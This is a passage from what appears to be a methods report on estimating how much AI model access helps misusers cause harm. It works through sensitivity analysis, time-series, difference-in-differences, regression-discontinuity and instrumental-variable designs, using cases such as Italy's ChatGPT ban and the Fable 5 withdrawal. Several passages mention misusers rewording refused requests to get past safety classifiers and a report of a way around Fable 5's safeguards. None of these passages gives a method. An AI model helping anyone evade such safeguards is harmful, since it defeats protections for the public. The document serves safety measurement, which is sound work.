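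Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, take account of a hidden factor's relation to the outcome as well as to access. They work with the risk ratio, which in the illustration is 28/10 = 2.8. Let RR_EU be the largest ratio by which any level of the hidden factor is more common among users than non-users, and RR_UD the largest ratio by which the factor changes the chance of success. They prove that

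true risk ratio ≥ observed risk ratio ÷ [RR_EU × RR_UD / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)]

Setting the two strengths equal, and asking how large they must be to bring the true ratio down to 1, gives a number now known as the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2.8 + √(2.8 × 1.8) ≈ 5.0

A hidden confounder could explain the whole association if it were five times as common among users and made success five times as likely, but not if both ratios were below 5. These figures help answer the vague objection that "something else" might be responsible, because a critic then has to name a confounder strong enough to explain the association.

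An estimate can have an E-value of 5.0 and still be far from the truth. In the illustration, skill is 4 times as common among users as among non-users and makes success up to 6 times as likely. Dividing the observed risk ratio of 2.8 by the resulting factor, 4 × 6 / 9 = 2.67, gives 1.05, so skill cannot quite explain the whole association. But the true risk ratio is only 1.17, because AI raises the average success rate from 17.5 to 20.5 per cent. Confounding accounts for five-sixths of the 18-point gap between users and non-users.

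An E-value of 5 is also not an unusually high bar for confounding among criminals. The cryptocurrency comparison's ratio of about 4.5 has an E-value of about 8.5, yet the invented mix of syndicates and small scammers explained the whole ratio. In that mix, syndicates were five times as common among scams with AI purchases and earned 100 times as much as small scammers. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) points out that E-values always exceed the observed ratio, which can make them look more reassuring than they should. For example, a ratio of 1.3 has an E-value of 1.92. E-values also cover only confounding, not errors from detection selection or from misjudging who used AI. Srivastava and Sah suggest reporting E-values for studies of AI incident databases, where those other errors are likely to be large.

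*Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) describes bounds, proposed by Sjölander, that use only the observed data and assume nothing about the strength of confounding. For the illustration, these bounds put the true risk ratio between 0.25 and 12.8, which means AI might cut misusers' success by three-quarters or multiply it almost thirteenfold.

The Windows data show that a sensitivity analysis can mislead if it tests only whether an effect is zero. Young and Dillon used a different measure, the share of the remaining variation in both adoption and the outcome that a hidden confounder would have to explain to eliminate the estimated effect. This share was 1.31 per cent for general performance, where the estimate was right, and 74.8 per cent for the targeted outcome, where the estimate was too large by a quarter. The true effect on the targeted outcome was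 so large that only a very strong confounder could have reduced the estimate to zero, but a much weaker one could make the estimate wrong by 11 points.

Young and Dillon recommend testing estimates against other values that matter for the decision, which Ding and VanderWeele's formula allows. Suppose a provider would restrict a model only if it multiplied misusers' success by at least 1.5. If the observed ratio is 2.8, a hidden confounder with both strengths at about 3.1 could mean that the true ratio is as low as 1.5. In the illustration, both of skill's strengths are greater than 3.1.

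## Comparisons before and after access changes

Comparing the same misusers before and after their access changes removes much of the confounding by skill, motive and money, because these rarely change much within a few weeks. The analyst still has to separate the effect of access from the effects of anything else that changed around the same time.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series follows one group and extends its earlier trend past the date when access changed. The usual equation is

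Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × Afterₜ + β₃ × Sinceₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the harm in week t, Afterₜ is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, Sinceₜ is the number of weeks since the change, and εₜ is the part the equation doesn't explain. The counterfactual is the old trend, β₀ + β₁t. The immediate jump is β₂ and the change in slope is β₃, so the estimated effect k weeks after the change is β₂ + β₃k.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else affecting the outcome changed at the same time. Analysts can't verify this, but they can look for signs that it is false. They can repeat the analysis with placebo dates, on which access did not change. If jumps of the same size appear at many of those dates, the jump at the real date is weak evidence that access had an effect. They can also check for a jump in a negative control outcome, which access could not have affected.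 A long, steady trend before the change makes the extrapolation more believable.

### ChatGPT's release and reports of cybercrime

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used this method to test whether malicious activity rose when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their first dataset covers 464,190,074 malicious IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines on the internet) that users reported to the website AbuseIPDB between January 2022 and October 2023. AbuseIPDB publishes figures for only the latest 30 days, so the researchers recovered the older ones from a web archive. Their second dataset has 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams submitted to the website Chainabuse between January 2021 and October 2023.

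The table gives their estimates with 95 per cent intervals. The last two rows follow from the others.

| | Addresses reported to AbuseIPDB | Scams reported to Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly level at the start | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Trend before the release, per week | +14,110 (−454 to 28,700) | +4.2 (1.3 to 7.2) |
| Jump at the release | +1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | +722 (416 to 1,028) |
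| Change in slope, per week | −16,670 (−35,300 to 1,961) | +10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) |
| Fitted weekly level just before the release | about 4.61 million | about 950 |
| Jump as a share of that level | 24% | 76% |

The negative change in slope accumulates every week, though Luu and Samuel call it trivial next to the jump of 1.12 million. By the end of October 2023 it would have cancelled about 70 per cent of the jump, leaving weekly reports only about 320,000 above the old trend. The interval for the slope change includes zero, so the data are also compatible with a jump that lasted. On Chainabuse, the estimated gap from the old trend widened from 722 reports a week to about 1,180.

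Bad weeks tend to follow bad weeks, but ordinary regression assumes that each week's unexplained variation is independent of the last. Luu and Samuel repeated the analysis with ARIMA models, which allow for this dependence. The correlation between neighbouring weeks on AbuseIPDB was about 0.6, so the 95 weeks contain roughly as much information as 24 independent ones. The estimated jump stayed at 1.12 million, but its interval widened to 518,000–1.72 million. For Chainabuse, they also controlled for the price of Bitcoin, since high prices might attract scammers. The estimated jump there became 700, with an interval from 58 to 1,342. Neither change in slope remained statistically significant, so the claim that cryptocurrency scams kept growing faster after the release depends on the simpler model.

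The Chainabuse numbers are also inconsistent. In a regression of this kind, the fitted weekly values must sum to the number of reports in the data. They sum to about 164,000, which is about 117,000 too few, and Luu and Samuel don't explain the difference.

Both jumps are large enough that something probably changed around the end of 2022, but it is much less clear whether ChatGPT caused the change. Luu and Samuel advise caution about causality. They note that a comparison series can help rule out other explanations, but they did not use one, so the estimate includes the effect of anything else that changed in late November.

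A change in reporting could cause a jump in reports without any rise in attacks. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a single large company could add many reports overnight. The earlier trend would mostly account for steady growth in the number of people reporting, but a new partner or a publicity campaign would produce a jump. A change in the files that the web archive saved might also produce one.

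The cryptocurrency data are also confounded by the collapse of FTX, then one of the world's largest exchanges, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release. Its customers became obvious targets for scammers offering to recover their money, and the publicity probably made other investors more willing to report scams. Controlling for Bitcoin's price accounts for little of this. Fewer than three weekly data points separate the two events, so the method can hardly distinguish their effects.

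Criminals need time to adopt a tool, which also makes an immediate jump hard to explain. To raise weekly reports by a quarter at once, misusers would have had to discover ChatGPT, learn what it was good for and use it in large operations within days. Gradual adoption would make the trend steeper, but on AbuseIPDB the trend went from a rise of 14,110 a week to a fall of about 2,560. The Chainabuse pattern, a jump followed by faster growth, is more consistent with gradual adoption, since fitting a straight line can make a rapid build-up over several weeks look like a jump. But Chainabuse is also the series that FTX would have affected.

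Repeating the comparison at placebo dates, when access did not change, would have been useful. So would a separate count of attacks that ChatGPT could not plausibly have helped with, such as password guessing by programs already running unattended. If reports of those attacks also rose by a quarter, a change in reporting or some wider change would explain the increase.

### Adding a comparison group

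Difference-in-differences uses people whose access did not change to estimate what would have happened to those whose access did:

effect = (change among people whose access changed) − (change in the comparison group)

With many people and dates, analysts usually estimate it from the regression

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β × Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where αᵢ absorbs every fixed difference between people, λₜ absorbs every event that affects all of them equally, and Dᵢₜ is 1 when person i has the new form of access at time t. The estimated effect is β.

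Suppose none of the invented misusers from the first section has the model in the first year, and the same 100 mostly skilled people adopt it in the second. Their average harm rises from $41,000 to $49,600, while that of the 100 non-users stays at $14,000. The difference between the two changes is $8,600, which is the true effect on those with access, and the analyst can calculate it without knowing who is skilled. The raw gap in the second year is $35,600 because it is still confounded by skill.

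This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the model, an assumption called parallel trends. Suppose a rise in cryptocurrency prices in the second year leads each skilled misuser to cause $5,000 more harm and each unskilled one $1,000 more, with or without AI. Average harm then rises by a further $4,200 among users but only $1,800 among non-users, because more of the users are skilled. The estimate becomes $11,000, which is $2,400 too high.

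*Proximal Difference-in-Differences for Causal Learning under Confounding and Outcome Drift* (Park, Lipkovich and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem with standard difference-in-differences, which allows hidden factors to affect the outcome but requires their effect to stay the same over time. Park and colleagues instead assume that trends would be parallel among people with the same recorded characteristics and hidden factors, and use two proxies to adjust for the hidden factors, as in the proximal methods described earlier. They developed the method for medical trials in which the control patients later receive the drug.

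The usual check on parallel trends is an event study, which estimates a separate difference between the groups for each period before and after the change. The differences before the change should be close to zero. An event study can expose a bad comparison group, but it can't prove that a group is good, particularly when the confidence intervals are wide or something else affects only one group on the date of the change.

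### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April. Economists have compared Italian software developers with developers in nearby countries, using public records of their activity on GitHub, a website for sharing and working on code. This evidence is about legitimate work, but misuse raises the same kind of question, which is how much less people achieve when they lose access to a model.

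The studies reached conflicting answers. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), then replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (2025), by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, later examined a longer period.

| Study | Developers | Comparison countries | Period | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
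|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | More than 8,000 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | About 50% fewer software releases among developers with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | More than 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No clear overall change in output; a rise of 8–9% among less experienced developers |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | 6.4% lower productivity, mainly among novices |

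The 50 per cent figure is the least reliable. A release is a finished version of a program, and on a typical day only 2.4 per cent of the developers with an organisation published one. The 2023 paper's main table has 16 estimates, covering four outcomes for two groups of developers over two periods, and the 50 per cent figure is the only one that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. About one estimate in 20 would reach that level by chance even if there were no effect.

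The 2024 study has much better checks. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear difference in trends before the ban. They repeated the analysis with a false ban one week earlier and, because the real ban fell just before Easter, with another in the week before Easter 2022. Neither placebo reproduced the result, and leaving out each comparison country in turn changed it little. They suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing down inexperienced developers, who found them harder to spot, though they can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

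Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for novices. They reasonably argue that four days is too short a period for software development, but a longer period gives Italy more time to diverge from its neighbours for other reasons. The studies also measure output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a developer did any productive work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues combined new projects, code changes and proposed changes into one measure.

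Only one country lost access, and an event in Italy could have affected thousands of developers at once. Kreitmeir and Raschky calculate their intervals as if unexplained changes in each developer's results were independent, and adding more Italians to the data doesn't fix this. Italians could also still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard during the ban, and many looked for ways around it, so none of the estimates measures the effect of losing AI altogether.

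The comparison countries let these studies control for changes that all the countries shared, which Luu and Samuel could not do. But even with daily public records for tens of thousands of people, the studies reached different conclusions about whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt novices. A study of misusers would have fewer people and much worse records of what they achieved.

### Synthetic control

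When no single comparison group resembles the treated one, analysts can build one from several. Synthetic control gives each comparison unit a weight ωᵢ, with no negative weights and a total of 1, so as to minimise

Σ over earlier periods (Y of the treated unitₜ − Σ ωᵢYᵢₜ)²

The counterfactual is the same weighted average after the change. For a ban in one country, the average might be 60 per cent France, 30 per cent Spain and 10 per cent Austria. The method assumes that a combination that closely matched the treated country before the ban would have continued to match it. To test this, analysts can fit the weights without the last few months before the ban and check whether the weighted average predicts those months. They can also repeat the analysis as if each comparison country had the ban, and see how often an effect as large as the treated country's appears.

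A close match over a short period can be luck, so the method needs a long history. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of two coding agents with CausalImpact, a related method that predicts one time series from others. The study had 461 days of data from before the introduction and 115 from after. An AI provider might have only a few weeks of data on a typical misuser before it bans the account.

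Synthetic difference-in-differences combines the two methods. It chooses weights for the comparison units and for the earlier periods, and allows a constant gap between the groups. Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, write all three methods as versions of the same formula:

effect = (treated after − weighted average of treated before) − Σ ωᵢ × (unit i after − weighted average of unit i before)

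Ordinary difference-in-differences gives every comparison unit and every earlier period equal weight. Synthetic control drops the "before" terms and uses the earlier periods only to choose ωᵢ. Quispe and Grijalba applied the methods to GitHub activity in 120 countries where ChatGPT was available at launch and 27 where it was not. These are again results about legitimate work, measured per 100,000 people:

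| Outcome | Baseline | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | 742 | +899* | +595 | +646* |
| Software projects | 1,098 | +1,657* | +465 | +205 |
| Developer accounts | 527 | +579* | +14 | +52 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The bottom row shows why the choice of comparison matters. The first method's estimate for developer accounts is much more likely to reflect faster growth that had already begun in the countries that got ChatGPT than an effect of ChatGPT itself. Read as an effect, it would mean that ChatGPT more than doubled the number of accounts almost immediately, and it nearly disappears once the comparison countries match the earlier trend. The increase in code uploads is more credible because all three methods give similar estimates, though the synthetic control estimate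 is too imprecise to exclude zero. Countries without ChatGPT included China, Russia and Iran, which are poor comparisons for most other countries under any weighting.

### Uneven improvement within one version

Often no comparison group exists, because a provider gives everyone a new model on the same day. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), a paper from Google, proposes using the fact that a new version improves more at some tasks than others. People who mostly write code may get a much better model, while people who mostly write prose get a slightly better one. In outline, each person's exposure to the improvement is

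exposureᵢ = Σ over tasks (share of person i's earlier use on task k × improvement on task k)

and the analyst tests whether the outcome rises more among people with greater exposure. For example, suppose a version improves coding by 10 points and writing by 2. Someone who used the old version 80 per cent for coding and 20 per cent for writing has an exposure of 8.4, and someone with the opposite mix has an exposure of 3.6.

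Google's researchers tested the method only on synthetic data, for which they knew the true effect. It recovered 81 to 88 per cent of that effect and missed the rest because past usage is an imperfect measure of what people do. When they corrected for this error, the estimate was 1.017 times the true effect, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.915 to 1.109. Using people's current mix of tasks instead of their earlier mix recovered only 62 per cent. Current use is a bad basis for the comparison because the new version can change what people use it for.

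A provider could try this with misusers it had already identified on the old version. The method estimates effects on how much people use a product, which does not measure harm, so the provider would need a different outcome. It would also have to assume that, without the release, harm by coders and by writers would have followed the same trend. That assumption fails if, for example, a new security flaw creates opportunities for coders in the week of the release. A longer history before the release improves the results. In Google's tests, extending it from three weeks to seven raised recovery from 78 to 87 per cent.

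### Restrictions that respond to threats

All of these methods become unreliable when the level of threat determines when a provider restricts access. Suppose a service averages 100 harmful incidents a week, with random variation, and its provider tightens access after a week with 140. The next week will have about 100 incidents on average even if the restriction does nothing. Comparing the two weeks would attribute the drop of about 40 incidents to the restriction, and so would overstate how much access had helped misusers.

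If the threat is growing steadily, the bias goes the other way. Suppose incidents rise by 10 a week, from 100 to 130 over four weeks, and a restriction then prevents 15 a week. The next four weeks average 140 incidents instead of the 155 they would have averaged without the restriction. Because the average beforehand was 115, the restriction would seem to have added 25 incidents a week in a simple comparison. Extending the earlier trend gives the right answer here only because the trend is a straight line. Providers are most likely to act when a threat is accelerating, and a straight line then underestimates how many incidents would have occurred without the restriction.

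A comparison group helps only if it faces the same threat. If a government restricts a model in the one country where attacks are surging, attacks in other countries won't show what would have happened in that country without the restriction.

A change in detection on the same date as the access change can also bias the comparison. Suppose restoring access raises actual misuse from 100 cases to 110, while a new classifier raises the share detected from 40 to 60 per cent. Recorded misuse then rises by 65 per cent, from 40 cases to 66. Difference-in-differences does not remove this error unless detection improves equally in the comparison group. Running the same version of the detector on data from both periods would help, as would using outcomes recorded outside the platform. If the new classifier also blocks requests, it changes access too, and even a perfect count of harm would combine the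 effect of blocking with the effect of restoring access.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's withdrawal of two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 has some features of a good natural experiment. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that barred foreign nationals from both models, received on 12 June, three days after their release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. The government restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Misusers did not choose these dates, and an analyst can check whether an outcome changes when access ends and changes back when it returns.

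Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the withdrawal to study legitimate programming. The study followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was whether a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, was accepted within seven days. The regression was

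Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0ᵢₜ + β₁P1ᵢₜ + β₃P3ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' requests before the release, during the first three days and after the restoration. The suspension is the baseline, so the effect of having Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃. It came to 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The placebo β₀ compares two periods without Fable 5 and should be near zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1.

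The withdrawal changed which model developers used. Fable 5's share of their pull requests fell from 82.3 per cent to 0.9 per cent, and Opus 4.8 took 74.6 per cent. After the restoration, Fable 5 recovered only to 26.9 per cent. Because only some pull requests used Fable 5 after it returned, Hua estimates a larger effect for those that did, 2.7 points, though this could also be zero. The success rate had little room to rise, since developers' requests already succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time and, in one sample, developers had accepted 95 per cent of their own requests. A better model might have saved time or produced better code without changing this measure.

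Misuse would be much harder to study. Misusers had Fable 5 for only three days before the withdrawal, too short for most to build an operation around it. Losing it would therefore have disrupted little, even if it could have helped them a great deal over six months. They also kept all of Anthropic's other public models, so the comparison is with Opus 4.8 and its rivals rather than with no AI.

The withdrawal may have changed nothing for the most dangerous requests, because Opus 4.8 was already answering the ones that Fable 5's classifiers flagged. Any measurable effect would have to come from requests that looked harmless, such as ordinary programming for a criminal project.

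Investigators may also find no misusers to count. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on these models in the operations behind its September report, though this is only weak evidence that they provide no uplift. Even if investigators found 30 misusers who had used Fable 5 in those three days, the interval would be wide. Hua's interval, based on 297 developers, extends almost 3 points on either side of the estimate, and with a tenth as many people and similar variation, it would extend about 9.

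The order responded to a possible threat, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. This is probably not the most serious source of bias. Neither the report nor the order depended on a rise in actual attacks, and Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Still, the publicity may have encouraged misusers to try Fable 5 when it returned.

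Detection is a bigger concern, because Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. More flags in July would therefore not show that restoring access increased misuse. According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks proactively and to tell the government about malicious activity, which could lead to more investigations of the same behaviour.

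Other things changed in the same weeks. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as CNA reported, so misusers lacked an alternative they might otherwise have had. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, a day before Fable 5 returned. Fable 5 also returned on different terms. Many subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and then had to pay extra. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June adds little evidence about misuse, since it went to trusted organisations.

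Anthropic could still attempt a narrower study of accounts that it had linked to malicious activity on older models before the release, comparing those that tried Fable 5 in its first three days with those that did not. Investigators would apply the same detector to every period and, where possible, trace harm outside the platform. Some of the evidence may already be gone, because Anthropic planned to delete business customers' traffic on these models after 30 days in almost all cases.

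## Access thresholds, waiting lists and random assignment

Anything else that changes in the same weeks can distort a before-and-after comparison. Comparing people whose access differed by chance during the same period avoids this problem. Some access rules already create such differences. A safety classifier may send one request to the newest model and an almost identical one to an older model because their scores fall on different sides of a cutoff. Waiting lists and staged releases can also leave access partly to chance, and a provider could go further by assigning access at random.

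### Just above and just below a cutoff

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it looks, and the provider sends requests that score 0.80 or more to an older model. A person whose request scores 0.81 probably differs little from one whose request scores 0.79, but only the second gets the new model's answer. If X is the score, c the cutoff and Y the harm the person causes over the next six months, the effect of getting the new model is

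effect at the cutoff = lim (x↑c) E[Y | X = x] − lim (x↓c) E[Y | X = x]

The first term is average harm as the score approaches the cutoff from below, and the second is average harm as it approaches from above. Few requests lie exactly at the cutoff, so analysts usually fit a line on each side and give the most weight to the requests nearest the cutoff. Including scores farther from the cutoff adds data, but the people being compared are less alike.

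The formula relies on continuity, which *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) describes as the key assumption. Average harm with the new model and average harm without it must each change smoothly with the score at the cutoff. Any sudden jump in observed harm there must then come from the rule. The assumption fails if something else changes at 0.80, such as when the provider also sends accounts on one side of the cutoff to investigators, who then uncover more harm.

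Some people above the cutoff will get the new model's help anyway, perhaps by rewording their request. This makes the design "fuzzy", so the analyst divides the jump in harm by the jump in access. Suppose that 95 per cent of people just below the cutoff get the new model's help and 4.0 per cent of people there cause harm, while just above it the figures are 55 and 3.4 per cent. Access then raises the rate of harm by 0.6/0.40, or 1.5 percentage points, among people whose access depended on which side of the cutoff they were on.

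The closest published precedent is *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), which studied 412 million comments that Facebook had scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and above a higher one it deleted them and warned the user. The researchers took each user's first comment within 0.05 of a threshold and followed the user afterwards. Among first-time offenders, deletion cut the number of further comments that Facebook hid or deleted in the next week by about half, a reduction of 0.117 per user from an average of 0.23 among users just below the threshold. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect.

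These results also show why a jump at an AI provider's cutoff might not be uplift. Deleting a comment leaves people able to write another, so the warning or the discouragement presumably changed their behaviour. A misuser who learns that a classifier has flagged their request may likewise give up out of fear. The drop in harm above the cutoff would then reflect both deterrence and the loss of the new model's help.

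### Users who adapt to refusals

*Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) shows that when users can influence their scores, regression discontinuity can fail even if they can't control which side of the cutoff they land on. In the paper's example, students may retake an exam only if they fail. Retaking it doesn't guarantee a pass, but the students who retake it and pass leave the failing group, while nobody moves the other way.

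Rewording a request after a refusal has the same effect. Suppose 1,000 misusers first score just below the cutoff and 1,000 just above it, with 400 determined people and 600 casual ones on each side. Ten per cent of the determined misusers and 1 per cent of the casual ones will cause harm, whichever model they get. All the determined misusers above the cutoff try again, and half of them now land just below it. An analyst who uses each person's last request sees this:

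| Last request | Determined | Casual | Share causing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cutoff (new model) | 600 | 600 | 5.5% |
| Just above the cutoff (older model) | 200 | 600 | 3.25% |

The new model appears to add 2.25 percentage points of harm, though it added none.

A density test, proposed by the economist Justin McCrary, can detect this by checking whether the number of cases jumps at the cutoff. A simpler version counts the cases in a narrow band on each side. If chance alone decided the side, 2,000 cases would nearly always split more evenly than 1,044 to 956. The split here is 1,200 to 800, which is strong evidence of adaptation. Finding no jump is less conclusive, because movements in opposite directions can cancel out. Ishihara and Sawada prove that the test can confirm the design only if any precise manipulation runs in one direction.

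The simplest remedy is to classify people by their first request near the cutoff, whatever they do next, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with comments. Users who reword a refused request then weaken the link between score and access, but the fuzzy estimator can handle that. This remedy doesn't help if the person has already practised on another account, or if refused users leave and the provider can no longer see what they do. When users leave, the analyst needs a record of harm from outside the platform.

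People can adapt more easily when they know a safeguard has acted. After a backlash in June 2026, Anthropic said its AI would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Switching models without telling users would give analysts cleaner data, but customers have a reasonable claim to know which model is answering them.

A provider may also combine several scores, such as one for the danger of the request and one for the account's past conduct. The cutoff is then a boundary in two or more dimensions. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the density test to this case by checking for a jump in density at each point along the boundary.

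### What a cutoff cannot reveal

The estimate applies only to requests near the cutoff, which are the hardest to classify. It doesn't cover requests that score 0.99, because the provider never lets the new model answer them. Using several cutoffs helps a little. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) uses this approach on Wikipedia, where software flags edits at several arbitrary scores. An AI provider that moved its cutoff from 0.80 to 0.70 would get an estimate at a second point, but neither estimate would cover the most dangerous requests.

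A cutoff can also change the behaviour of people who never come near it. In *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026) study an experiment in Malawi that offered some students about $10 if they scored in the top 15 per cent on an exam. Comparing students on either side of the cutoff suggests that the money improved later test scores. But the researchers estimate that the contest itself lowered scores by more than twice as much as the money raised them, possibly because it discouraged students who thought they had little chance. A strict safety cutoff might similarly drive misusers away before they send anything suspicious, and a comparison at the cutoff would miss all of that benefit. To separate the two effects, Imai and colleagues need cutoffs that vary at random between people and an assumption about how people would rank under each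 cutoff.

### Refusals that happen by chance

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request from one person and answer an almost identical request from another. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses this randomness and public collections of conversations to estimate how a refusal affects whether users of 15 models send another message. For about half of the models that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. For one model, the raw gap between refused and answered requests shrank from 21 points to 3 after adjustment for the content of the request, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early anyway.

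A provider could use the method to estimate harm by linking each conversation to what the person did later. However, a chance refusal may delay help by a minute instead of preventing it. In one group of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, users retried or escalated the refused request in 78 per cent of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal. The method also works only for requests that the model sometimes answers. Kireyev had to leave out Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68 per cent of risky requests, often so predictably that there was little random variation to study. The method therefore cannot measure the effect of answering the most dangerous requests if the model reliably refuses them.

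### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable, or instrument, changes people's access but has no other connection with the harm they cause. Suppose a provider draws lots to decide who gets a model early. Let Z be 1 for people in the early group and 0 for people in the late group, and let D be 1 for people who actually have access. The Wald formula is

effect of access = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0])

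In an invented example, 30 per cent of misusers in the early group have access, while 5 per cent of those in the late group get it through stolen accounts. Over the period, 1.5 per cent of the early group and 1.0 per cent of the late group cause serious harm, so the effect of assignment is half a percentage point. The draw changed access for only 25 in every 100 people, and those 25 must account for the whole difference. The effect of access on them is therefore (1.5 − 1.0)/(0.30 − 0.05), or 2 percentage points.

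*Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) lists the four assumptions that researchers usually make:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail with misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The instrument changes access | Misusers in the late group all buy stolen accounts |
| Exogeneity | Nothing affects both the instrument and harm | The provider puts its most trusted customers in the early group |
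| Exclusion | The instrument affects harm only through access | People in the early group think investigators are watching them |
| Monotonicity | The instrument never moves anyone's access the opposite way | A cautious misuser avoids a model offered under their own name, but would otherwise have bought anonymous access |

Only relevance is easy to check from the data. The formula magnifies failures of exclusion. If being in the early group raised harm by 0.1 points through some route other than access, the estimate in the example would rise by 0.4 points.

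Compliers are people who have access only when the instrument assigns it to them, and defiers are people who have access only when it does not. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) gives an example of how defiers can distort an estimate. In one of two equally large groups, 20 per cent of people are compliers, and the treatment raises their outcome by 1. In the other, 10 per cent are defiers, and the treatment raises their outcome by 4. For the two groups combined, the Wald formula gives an effect of −2, although the treatment raises the outcome of everyone whose behaviour the instrument changes.

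If there are no defiers, the formula gives the average effect among compliers, who make up 25 per cent of the total in the misuse example. The estimate does not cover the 70 per cent who would lack access either way or the 5 per cent who would have it either way. That 5 per cent may well be the most resourceful and dangerous.

An analyst generally can't tell which individuals are compliers, but *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (2025) points out that the analyst can still estimate their share and recorded characteristics. Suppose novices with access make up 18 per cent of the early group and 3 per cent of the late group. The draw therefore gave access to an extra 15 novices per 100 people. With 25 compliers per 100 people, 60 per cent of the compliers are novices. An estimate based on these compliers would be more useful to a developer worried mainly about novices than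 to one worried about state agencies.

### Which instruments would work

A rollout order works as an instrument if the provider chose it at random, but providers usually have reasons for their order. Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* analyses this gap with difference-in-differences, which still requires parallel trends. Invitations to powerful cyber models are worse instruments, because developers choose the first organisations for their importance or trustworthiness.

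Review delays look more promising. Two similar people may apply for extra access a week apart, and the second may wait much longer because the reviewers have a backlog. An applicant's waiting time is a bad instrument, since reviewers presumably take longer over suspicious applications. The length of the queue on the day someone applies is a better one, but it can also fail. For example, the discovery of a serious software flaw might bring a rush of applicants and also give misusers more to attack, so long queues would coincide with more harm for reasons unrelated to access.

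If the provider assigns applications to reviewers at random, the reviewer's strictness could serve as the instrument instead. Medical researchers use doctors' prescribing preferences in a similar way. Monotonicity requires that a lenient reviewer would also approve anyone a strict reviewer approves. This fails if one reviewer is tough on students and another on foreign companies.

New verification rules are a poor instrument even when their timing is unrelated to threats. Requiring a passport reduces access, but it also makes the remaining users easier to identify, which may deter them from causing harm by any means. Regional restrictions are also poor instruments because countries differ in too many other ways. Service outages are closer to random, but they usually end within hours, so a misuser can wait.

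The choice of outcome can bias the estimate even when a perfect lottery assigns access. If the provider measures harm by its own safety flags, people with access will have more flags because they have more logs. The instrument then affects recorded harm directly, so the Wald formula would show an effect even if the model helped nobody.

### Waiting lists

When a programme has more applicants than places, a random waiting list is a fair way to fill it. The provider ranks applicants at random and makes offers down the list until enough people accept. *Estimating the effect of treatments allocated by randomized waiting lists* (de Chaisemartin and Behaghel, 2015) shows that applicants who receive an offer differ from those who do not, so a simple comparison of the two groups can be biased.

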